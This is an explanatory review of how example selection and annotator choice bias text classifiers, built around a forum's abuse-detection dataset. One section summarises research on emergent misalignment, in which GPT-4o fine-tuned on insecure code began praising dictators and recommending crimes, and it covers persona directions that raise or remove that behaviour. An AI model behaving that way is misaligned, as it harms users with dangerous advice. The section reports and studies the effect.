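The crowd workers had taken shortcuts, some of which may have come from the sample answers in their guidelines. Many wrote a false hypothesis by adding a word like "nobody" or "no". For a hypothesis that was neither true nor false, they often added a purpose or an adjective, which made it longer. These hypotheses had a median length of 9 tokens, while 60% of the true ones had 7 or fewer. The problem lay entirely in how the examples were distributed, since each one was correct.

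Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading inference models that took both sentences as input. The best one scored 93% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 73% on the rest. Its overall score of 86.5% was therefore a poor measure of how well it could compare two sentences. The gap doesn't prove that the model relied on the same cues, since examples without cues may be harder for other reasons too.

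Having a language model write the examples doesn't avoid the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on those in SNLI, so hypotheses from different models may share shortcuts that differ from those in SNLI.

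### Deleting or reweighting examples

Deleting examples to remove a cue can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing each cue across the labels instead.

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to do this for thousands of words at once without collecting any new data. They gave each example i a weight qᵢ and looked for weights that satisfied, for every word and every label,

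(total weight of examples with the word and the label) / (total weight of examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

In SNLI they included 3,866 words. The average departure from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040, and it fell further on two of the three other datasets. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the reweighted examples and compared its accuracy on test examples where a word appeared with its usual label to its accuracy on those where the label was unusual for that word.

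After reweighting, the SNLI models still did better on the usual labels, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance was below one in ten trillion. That figure measures the strength of the evidence for bias, not the size of the bias. The evidence was weaker than before, so the method may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not remove the bias.

One likely reason is a lack of variety. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To balance the word across three labels, each of those 13 examples would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, and the model would still be trained on only 13 such examples. Reweighting also roughly doubled the average imbalance among 200 randomly chosen word pairs in SNLI, from 0.059 to 0.122, so a model could relearn much of the old pattern from these pairs.

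Another method gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model can already solve. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), this raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.2 percentage points. This tiny gain probably understates the benefit, because models can score well by using cues that the test set shares with the training set.

This evidence suggests that finding more acceptable comments in dialect would help the forum more than giving the existing 50 a larger weight. In Wang and Russakovsky's image experiments, adding new examples also worked better than reweighting existing ones.

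### When a group's share matters

A sample can also contain too few examples from a group. When the share of dialect comments in the sample grows, the effect on how well a classifier handles them varies greatly from group to group.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the size of the fine-tuning set fixed and varied one group's share of it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did this with images of digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments. For the comments, they fine-tuned BERT on 24,000 examples to classify each comment as toxic or non-toxic. The table shows roughly how much accuracy on a group rose as its share went from 0% to 100%, when the researchers trained all the weights. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases.

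| Data | Groups compared | Rise in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the photographs | 12.9 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation, or none | 9.4 |
| Comments | Mention of race, or none | 3.7 |
| X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| Comments | Mention of religion, or none | 3.1 |
| Comments | Mention of gender, or none | 2.3 |
| Comments | Two random halves | 0.8 |
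| X-rays | Women or men | 0.4 |

When they trained only the last layer, shares made almost no difference to accuracy on the comments.

Alloula and colleagues checked three common explanations for these differences: how rare a group was in the earlier training data, how badly the model initially did on it, and how uneven its labels were. None held across all the datasets, but in the comment data the second and third correlated very strongly with the benefit of a larger share. That analysis had only 12 groups, but it is the closest to the forum's task, so those two explanations can't yet be ruled out for abuse detection.

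How far apart the groups already were inside the model did predict the benefit in every dataset. A model turns each comment into a list of numbers, Z, before it assigns a label. Alloula and colleagues compared these lists between two groups, among examples with the same correct label. They used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

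They also proved a limit for the case where Z stays fixed and only the last layer changes. Take two classifiers whose training sets differ only in the groups' shares. If the distance is at most ε for both labels, then for each group

| difference in accuracy on the group | ≤ 2ε + | difference in overall accuracy |

If ε is 0.05 and the overall accuracies differ by 1 point, accuracy on the group can differ by at most 11 points. This bound is loose, and the experiments support the argument more strongly. With full fine-tuning or training from scratch, the correlation between distance and sensitivity to shares ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across the datasets. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by X-ray type raised accuracy by two to three points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect, as expected from the distances.

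The forum could run a few hundred provisionally labelled comments through its base model and measure the distance between dialect and other comments. Small samples inflate the estimate, so it should compare the result with the distance between random groups of the same size. A small distance would mean that more dialect comments are unlikely to help, but the classifier could still do badly on the dialect.

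The main experiments all used larger fine-tuning sets than the forum's, and shares may matter more with less data. In *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?*, Queiroz Neto, Carlos and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model of eye images on a Brazilian dataset and found that bias across gender and age groups increased as they used less data.

### The same examples with a different base model

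Many organisations reuse a public dataset instead of sampling their own text. A dataset's effect can depend on the base model, so one that is fair with one model may not be fair with another. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) collected 19 Bengali datasets for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. They fine-tuned two base models on each dataset, a design that resembles cross-tuning. The models were mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali.

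They tested the 38 resulting models mainly on pairs of sentences that differed only in the identity they expressed. In one pair, both sentences said that water is an important element of the environment, but the first used "pani", the usual word for water in Bangladesh, and the second used "jol", the usual word among Indian Bengalis. An mBERT model gave the first a positive score of 0.98 and the second 0.11.

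Of the 38 models, 61% scored male identities higher and 24% scored female ones higher. For religion, 61% favoured Muslim identities and 24% Hindu ones, and for nationality, 50% favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26% Indian ones. Some datasets biased both base models in the same direction, but others did not. Two datasets led mBERT to favour female identities and BanglaBERT to favour male ones, and another led mBERT to favour Indian identities and BanglaBERT to favour Bangladeshi ones.

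Das and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these reversals could come from the random seed. Their tests used thousands of sentences, enough to make even a small preference statistically significant. They also didn't check whether the original labels were right, so their results don't separate the effect of choosing the examples from the effect of labelling them. Still, the results are a good reason not to call a dataset unbiased after testing it with only one base model.

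Researchers found no significant link between a model's biases and the gender, religion or nationality of the people who made the dataset. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because the makers of only 12 datasets replied and most were Muslim men from Bangladesh.

### Narrow data with broad effects

The examples can also change how a text-generating model behaves far outside the task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises their results. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. It gave such misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

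In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code affected what the model learned. Nadaf did not see this difference in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on code framed as teaching material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

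One explanation is that bad examples are evidence about what kind of character is speaking, and the model then plays this character on every subject. Nadaf tested this by running the model on identical answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. The differences in the model's internal activity formed a small set of directions, a "persona subspace", much of which was shared across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activity. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random set of directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

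This is strong evidence that the directions matter in that one model, but the intervention was imprecise. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to act as any bad character. The effect of blocking may also be temporary. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restricted a different set of internal features and prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further training.

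Another explanation is that behaving badly in general is easier to learn. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a model can learn to confine bad behaviour to the narrow task, but behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict the effect. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in an artificial dataset, misalignment spread further between subjects when the model had previously learned the task well. These explanations are compatible, since a character the model has already learned could be the easy solution.

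### Disputes about the measurements

Researchers disagree about how large and how general the effect is. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on this and related kinds of misalignment often rests on vague concepts and fragile datasets. In the usual test, another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The choice of judge affects the classifications somewhat. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compared GPT-4o's classifications with those of two newer judges and found Cohen's kappas of 0.90 and 0.76.

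The small number of test questions is a bigger problem. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with about 3,200 test items. They expressed each change as

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers stayed close to zero. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code dataset scored 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18, so a clean result on the short test can miss a real change.

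The short test can also overcount. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) found that several ordinary, harmless datasets seemed to cause the effect in a small Qwen model. When they read the answers themselves, they concluded that the test had counted many that didn't qualify.

Differences between datasets may partly reflect training settings. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually rose as a model fitted its training data more closely, and they criticise claims about datasets that overlook the learning rate. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that learned the data equally well with much less misalignment. Domingues and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, whereas *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*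 (2026) halved its usual rate for two models whose answers to test questions degraded at that rate. Some of the models that Domingues and colleagues rank as resistant may simply have learned less from the data.

Differences in answer length between examples can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a misaligned model and protected it against further training on bad advice. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, retraining on bad advice made the model misaligned again.

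Nearly all of this evidence comes from flawed or harmful examples, so it does not show that ordinary labels have the same effect. In one of Nadaf's comparisons, training on a mixture of bad data from four subjects led to misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a matching harmless mixture. Zhang and colleagues found some misalignment even after training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, though less than with the most downvoted ones. This may be because further training weakened the model's earlier safety tuning. The forum's classifier only chooses between two labels, so the concern applies more to organisations that fine-tune a chatbot on written answers. They should check those answers for careless or harmful advice before using them.

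### Random, stratified or targeted sampling

A random sample keeps the forum's proportions and requires no assumptions about which groups or words will cause trouble, but it captures few rare cases. The table shows what the forum could expect from 2,000 comments under three plans. The third plan reserves 400 places for randomly chosen dialect comments.

| Sample | Abusive dialect comments | Acceptable dialect comments | Abusive share of other comments |
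|---|---|---|---|
| Reported comments | 150 | 50 | 50% |
| Random | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Stratified, with 400 dialect comments | 40 | 360 | 10% |

Eight comments are far too few to teach a model what abuse looks like in the dialect. Stratified sampling, which sets the number from each group in advance, gives five times as many and leaves no link between dialect and abuse in the sample. But the forum must recognise the dialect before labelling, and reserving places for one group leaves fewer for others. Alloula and colleagues' results suggest reserving places for groups that the base model already separates strongly, and otherwise spending the money on better data overall. They warn against aiming for precise ratios.

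Targeted sampling means searching for examples that the sample lacks. The forum could train a crude classifier on single words, list the words that best predict abuse, and search its archive for acceptable comments that contain them. This adds variety, which reweighting can't do. It also takes little extra labelling. If the forum labels another 110 randomly chosen dialect comments, which is about 5% more labelling, about 99 should be acceptable and 11 abusive. Adding them to the reported sample would bring the dialect comments to about 161 abusive and 149 acceptable, close to the even split among the other comments.

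The added comments could introduce a cue of their own. If most of them came from the forum's cooking section, the classifier could learn that dialect comments are acceptable when they mention food. The forum should draw them from many threads and then run the crude classifier again. Targeting helps only with cues that somebody has thought to look for, which is a reason to keep part of the sample random.

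Training on a sample with a higher proportion of abusive comments than the forum will make the classifier's probabilities too high. If half the sample is abusive and the sample is otherwise representative, a score of 50% corresponds to a probability of only about 10% on the forum. The forum can correct for this by raising the score at which it flags a comment, but it needs a separate random sample to choose that score.

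None of these studies compared the three methods on a dataset as small as the forum's. A reasonable plan would be to draw most of the abusive examples from reported comments, add a random sample of ordinary comments, reserve some of the labels for comments in the dialect, and hold back a few hundred more until the first trial model has shown which examples are missing.

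## Choosing the annotators and combining their labels

The forum has chosen its comments and has five people to label them, one of whom will do 40% of the work. A model trained on their labels may learn their habits rather than what abuse is. If the same people also labelled the test comments, the forum can't tell from good test scores which the model has learned.

### Models that learn the annotator

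*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports the foundational experiments on this problem. They used three datasets for which crowd workers wrote the text and supplied the answers. Two contain multiple-choice questions. The third, MultiNLI (MNLI), contains sentence pairs in which the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. A few people wrote much of each dataset.

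Geva and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT on each dataset twice, once on the plain text and once with the writer's identifier added to every example. If the writer's identity were irrelevant to the answer, the identifier should not have helped.

| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Share written by the most productive one | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
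| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 10% | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Accuracy rose on all three, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

A model can often identify who wrote an example without being given annotator identifiers. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to do this, and its F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA annotators. (F1 combines the share of a person's examples that the model correctly attributes to them with the share of its attributions to that person that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) It scored 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA annotator, but below 0.5 for the most productive MNLI annotators.

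They then tested whether models could handle examples from annotators who were not in the training data. For each dataset, they picked five groups of five annotators who had written little, trained on everyone else's examples, and compared accuracy on each group with accuracy on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five groups. On MNLI, the differences ranged from a 4.6-point drop to a 2.5-point gain. The CommonsenseQA results varied too much between runs to support a firm conclusion.

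Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on unseen annotators because those annotators wrote harder questions. They held out one productive annotator at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set, removing others to keep its size constant. If the questions were just hard, the added examples should have made little difference. But on both question-answering datasets, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most productive annotators. On OpenBookQA, 10% of one annotator's examples was only about 35 to 130 questions. They did not repeat this test on the groups of minor annotators, so some of the 23-point fall may still reflect harder questions.

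On MNLI the added examples made hardly any difference. Geva and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and more even spread of work made the model less sensitive to any one writer. With 380 writers and about 1,000 examples from each, the model is trained on many ways of writing a contradiction, and no one's style dominates. MNLI still has annotator bias, though, because many of its writers used the same shortcuts. Holding out annotators exposes only the habits that differ between people, since a shortcut that everyone shares still works on an unseen annotator's examples.

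Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions about television clips. They gave RoBERTa the questions and answers without the video, so it had only the wording to use. With the ten most productive annotators in both training and test data, it scored 50.6%, compared with 20% for random guessing. When they trained on nine of these annotators and tested on the tenth, accuracy fell in nine of the ten cases, by 2 to 21 points. In the remaining case it rose by 23 points, and models trained on any one of the other annotators also did well on this person's questions. Annotators differ in how easy their questions are to guess, so the result from any single held-out person is hard to interpret.

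### When annotators only choose labels

The forum's users wrote its comments, so the text contains no trace of the annotator's style. If the forum assigns comments to annotators at random, the classifier can't use a comment's text to predict who labelled it. It will learn a blend of the five annotators' standards in which the busiest annotator counts for 40%.

Assigning comments by topic would be worse. If one strict annotator labels everything from the gaming section, the classifier can learn that gaming words are a sign of abuse. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found a similar problem in a hate-speech dataset. Comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters had happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A model trained on it could learn to treat misspellings as a sign that a comment is harmless.

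Random assignment solves this problem at no cost, but it leaves the forum dependent on the judgement of five people.

### How many independent labels the forum has

Two labels from the same person are more alike than two from different people, because a strict annotator is strict every time. The within-annotator correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if knowing who labelled a comment doesn't help you predict the label, and 1 if each annotator gives the same label to every comment they see.

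Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the standard correction for such clusters, the Kish design effect:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

effective sample size = N / D

Here N is the total number of labels and n is the number in each cluster. They apply it to groups of annotators who share working conditions, but it applies equally to labels that share an annotator. The forum's workloads are unequal, so n must be an average in which each annotator counts in proportion to their labels:

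n = (800² + 4 × 300²) / 2,000 = 500

If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + (500 − 1) × 0.05 = 25.95. The forum's 2,000 labels then estimate the rate of abuse about as well as 77 independent labels would. If the annotators mark 10% of a random sample as abusive, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Treating the labels as independent would give a margin of 1.3 points.

Spreading the same work over more people helps a great deal:

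| Who supplies the 2,000 labels | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with 800, four with 300 each | 25.95 | 77 |
| Five with 400 each | 20.95 | 95 |
| Ten with 200 each | 10.95 | 183 |
| Twenty with 100 each | 5.95 | 336 |
| A hundred with 20 each | 1.95 | 1,026 |

Having the same five people label more comments hardly helps, because with equal workloads their effective sample size cannot exceed 5 / 0.05 = 100, however many they label.

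These figures apply to the estimated rate of abuse, not the classifier's accuracy. A classifier trained on the forum's labels should do much better than one trained on 77 comments, because the labels still cover 2,000 different texts and anyone would call most threats and slurs abuse. The small effective sample size matters for deciding where ordinary rudeness ends and abuse begins, because the forum has only five opinions on that.

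A large effective sample size doesn't remove bias either. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, if a fraction f of the labels come from people whose probability of choosing an answer has shifted by δ, the overall rate of that answer shifts by f × δ, whatever the correlation. If the forum's busiest annotator marks 10 percentage points more comments as abusive than the others do, that person raises the overall rate by 4 points when supplying 40% of the labels and by 2 points when supplying 20%.

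Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with shifts that many annotators share, such as those that might follow weeks of reading distressing material. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of it in preference data. They use illustrative values of ρ because no one has measured it for people who label preferences.

### Do demographic groups label differently?

Organisations that want varied opinions often recruit annotators by demographic group, and there is good evidence that groups differ on average. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of groups on Wikipedia comments that both had labelled. Native English speakers marked 16.9% of comments as toxic, and non-native speakers 11.8%. Women marked 16.4% and men 12.1%. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that women also gave AI-generated images higher average harm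 scores than men did.

Differences can be larger when a text is about the annotators' own group. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Three ratings came from members of the group the post discussed and three from outsiders. In 27.5% of cases, members and outsiders disagreed about whether the post was toxic.

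Chance explains part of this, because panels of three are small. If 30% of a population find a post toxic, two random panels of three from that population will reach different majority verdicts about 34% of the time. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence than their number. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. An organisation can't assume that members of a targeted group will always be the stricter judges.

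Despite these averages, knowing a person's demographics barely helps predict how they will label a particular comment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed three datasets with about 9 to 81 labels per text. No single characteristic, such as age or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels for the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

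The two sets of findings are compatible. In the Wikipedia data, the gap between non-native speakers (11.8%) and native speakers (16.9%) accounts for only about 0.5% of the variance in yes-or-no labels if the groups are equally large. But hiring only native speakers instead of only non-native speakers would still raise the share of comments labelled toxic by more than two-fifths. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast when they gave language models the annotators' demographics. Predictions of individual labels hardly improved, but predictions of a text's average label clearly did, because averaging mostly cancels out personal differences but not group differences.

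Some reported group differences may also be less certain than they seemed. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, found significant effects of race and age. Maurer and colleagues repeated the analysis, then added a personal baseline for each annotator because some people give higher ratings to everything. The estimated differences barely changed, but their standard errors became about 3.5 times as large, and none of the effects remained significant. The group differences may be real, but 262 people are too few to establish them.

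This real dataset has the same clustering problem as the forum example. A 3.5-fold increase in the standard error corresponds to a design effect of about 12. Since each person had rated about 50 comments, that implies a within-annotator correlation of roughly 0.23, after allowing for differences between the comments. The correlation for raw yes-or-no labels would be lower, because those also vary with the comment, but the 0.05 assumed for the forum is probably not too high.

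Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, also found that individuals matter more than groups. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual labels in five datasets with 2,614 annotators in total. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an identifier, as Geva and colleagues had done, improved them far more. Neither helped noticeably with annotators absent from the training data. The improvement from demographics came mostly from people with a unique combination of characteristics, whom the model could identify individually. All the annotators were in the United States, so differences between countries could be larger.

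Demographic effects can also depend on the text and on annotators' other traits. In POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In another dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals, a pattern that looking only at age would hide. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that annotators' opinions about toxicity and religion also help explain polarised labels, and that the contrast between groups is often larger when their views are further apart.

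A second panel of annotators may judge differently from the first even if their demographics match. Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of a large international dataset into two demographically similar halves, and only about half of the effects they found appeared in both.

This is a reason for the forum to hire more annotators before worrying about exact quotas. It should still avoid a panel drawn entirely from one group, and it needs some annotators who read the minority dialect well. Reading it well depends on knowledge as much as identity, and the forum can test for it with a few dozen dialect comments. If the forum doesn't record who its annotators were, nobody can investigate group differences later. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, more than half report no annotator demographics.

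### Screening annotators for agreement and consistency

Testing candidates also determines whose judgements the model learns. For InstructGPT, an influential model trained on human preferences and published in 2022, OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors. They chose people partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own, both on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank several answers. The researchers also graded candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts.

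This screening makes sense if the researchers' view is the standard. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the annotators' role in this case "extension", because they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. The same test would be a poor way to find out what the public thinks, since it rejects people who disagree with the company. High agreement among the annotators who pass is partly a result of the selection.

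OpenAI asked a second group of labellers, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training data, to compare the models. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the screened labellers did. But the second group came from the same contracting companies, so the result is limited evidence about how other people would have judged the answers.

Another way to screen annotators is to check whether each one rates similar material consistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with rating scales of up to 100 points. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency, and found one in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

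Some annotators' ratings of the same content varied widely. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Most annotators were inconsistent at least occasionally. Their demographic and psychological characteristics were poor predictors of inconsistency, so an employer can't use them to screen for consistent annotators.

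In PluriHarms, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, a difference that random noise alone should not produce.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistent ratings bias the data towards permissiveness. They may be right, but the rating scale could also explain the result. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Filtering by consistency could therefore remove lenient or thoughtful annotators along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

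A safer use of repeated items is to find comments or questions that people can't judge reliably. The forum could show each annotator 20 earlier comments again after a week. If most annotators change their minds about the same comments, the guidelines probably need another rule. If one person changes far more labels than the others, the forum should talk to that person and read the labels before deleting anything. It should also compare the results with and without that person's work, because a filter that changes 18.6% of verdicts affects which standard the labels follow as well as their quality.

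### What majority voting does to a minority view

Most projects that collect several labels for each item reduce them to one. *Web(er) of Hate* counted 48 hate-speech datasets that use a simple majority vote, 27 that bring in additional annotators, and eight that resolve disagreements in meetings.

Suppose a fraction p of all possible annotators would call a comment abusive. A panel of three calls it abusive if at least two of its members do, which has the probability

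3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.3, this is 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216. A panel of five needs at least three votes, and the probability falls to 0.163. The table shows how often each arrangement labels a comment abusive:

| Share of people who find the comment abusive | One annotator | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
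| 70% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |

Voting improves the labels if the 30% minority have misread the comment, because it removes many of their mistakes. But the minority may be the people whom the comment insults, in which case voting removes many of their objections, and a larger panel removes more. On comments like this, a classifier trained on votes from panels of five would give abuse about half the probability that a survey of users would suggest.

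Majority voting also makes an error more likely when most annotators would make it, so adding votes helps only when most annotators are right. If 80% of the available annotators misread a friendly dialect word as an insult, a panel of three will get it wrong 89.6% of the time, and a panel of five 94.2%.

Voting would also leave the forum with a less varied set of comments. With three labels per comment, its budget of 2,000 labels would cover only 667 comments, and it already has few examples of dialect abuse.

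### Alternatives to the majority vote

A model of annotator reliability gives more influence to people who seem to make fewer mistakes. In the version by Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, each annotator has their own true positive rate and false positive rate. The model combines these with the labels by Bayes' rule:

P(abusive | labels) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Here π is the probability of abuse before anyone has labelled the comment, a is the probability of these labels if the comment is abusive, and b is their probability if it is acceptable.

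Suppose two strict annotators call a comment abusive and a careful one calls it acceptable. The strict annotators each catch 90% of abusive comments but also mark 40% of acceptable ones as abusive. The careful annotator catches 80% and wrongly marks 5% of acceptable ones. Then a = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 and b = 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. If 10% of comments are abusive, the probability that this one is abusive is about 11%, but a majority vote would label it abusive.

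Nobody knows the annotators' true error rates, so the method of Liu, Thekinen and colleagues estimates them from the labels. It starts with the average of the labels, uses it to estimate each person's reliability, revises the probable answers using those estimates, and repeats. A person who often disagrees with the others will therefore usually look unreliable. If only one of the forum's annotators understands the dialect, the method may give that person less influence on the comments that the others get wrong. The method also includes group effects, which help to estimate the reliability of people who have labeled few comments, but it assumes that every comment has one true label.

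Soft labels keep the proportion of votes. If two of three annotators call a comment abusive, the training target is 67% instead of "abusive". The usual training loss for a target q and a predicted probability p is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is lowest when p equals q, so the classifier learns to predict how divided people are. With three annotators the target can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is a crude estimate for any one comment. And a target of 67% doesn't show whether the third person made a mistake or held a different view. As Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, point out, soft labels also can't provide a prediction for any particular annotator.

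A developer can train a model to predict each annotator's label separately. The simplest design has one shared text model and a separate output layer for each annotator, but it works badly when each annotator has supplied few labels. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) tested this design in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, using three datasets about offensive language, irony and racial bias. In predicting each annotator's labels, it had a lower average F1 score than a model trained only on the combined labels, which made the same prediction for every annotator. On the offensive-language data, the design with separate layers scored 61.9 out of 100 and the combined-label model scored 66.8.

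Mokhberian and colleagues represented each annotator as a list of numbers, which they added to the list representing the text. All annotators then shared one output layer, so predictions for those with few labels could benefit from everyone else's labels. This raised the score on the offensive-language data to 69.7.

Golazizian and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by first training a model on labels from a few people who had labelled everything, then adapting it to each new annotator with up to 128 of that person's labels. One of their datasets had 2,000 Reddit posts, the same number of texts as the forum's dataset, but all 24 annotators had labelled every post. Even the version with the fewest labels, in which six people label every post and 18 newcomers label 128 each, would need about 14,300 labels, seven times the forum's budget.

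| Method | What it records if two of three annotators call a comment abusive | Main requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Abusive" | Several labels per comment | Removes minority views, right or wrong |
| Reliability model | A probability that depends on who voted which way | Comments that several annotators have labelled | Can mistake knowledge for unreliability |
| Soft label | 67% abusive | Several labels per comment | Mixes mistakes with differences in values |
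| Separate predictions | Each person's label | Many labels from each annotator | Leaves the final decision open |

None of these methods can fix the forum's original design, in which only one person labels each comment. With no other labels to vote with, the only way to tell a strict annotator from one who happened to be given more abusive comments is to compare how often each labels comments abusive overall.

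### One standard or several?

The forum must eventually remove a comment or leave it up, which is a strong argument for a single standard. Users can follow a rule only if moderators apply it consistently, and they can appeal a decision more easily if the forum can say which rule it applied. *Web(er) of Hate* accepts single labels for datasets with prescriptive guidelines, which tell annotators to apply a given definition whatever their own opinions. An annotator who departs from the definition under these guidelines has made a mistake, and in Coyne's "extension" role the designers are free to overrule it.

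Keeping every disagreement would also preserve inconsistencies and mistakes that have nothing to do with values. The person who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 was being inconsistent, not expressing three legitimate perspectives. Similarly, if two annotators misread a dialect word, their error should not remain part of the training target.

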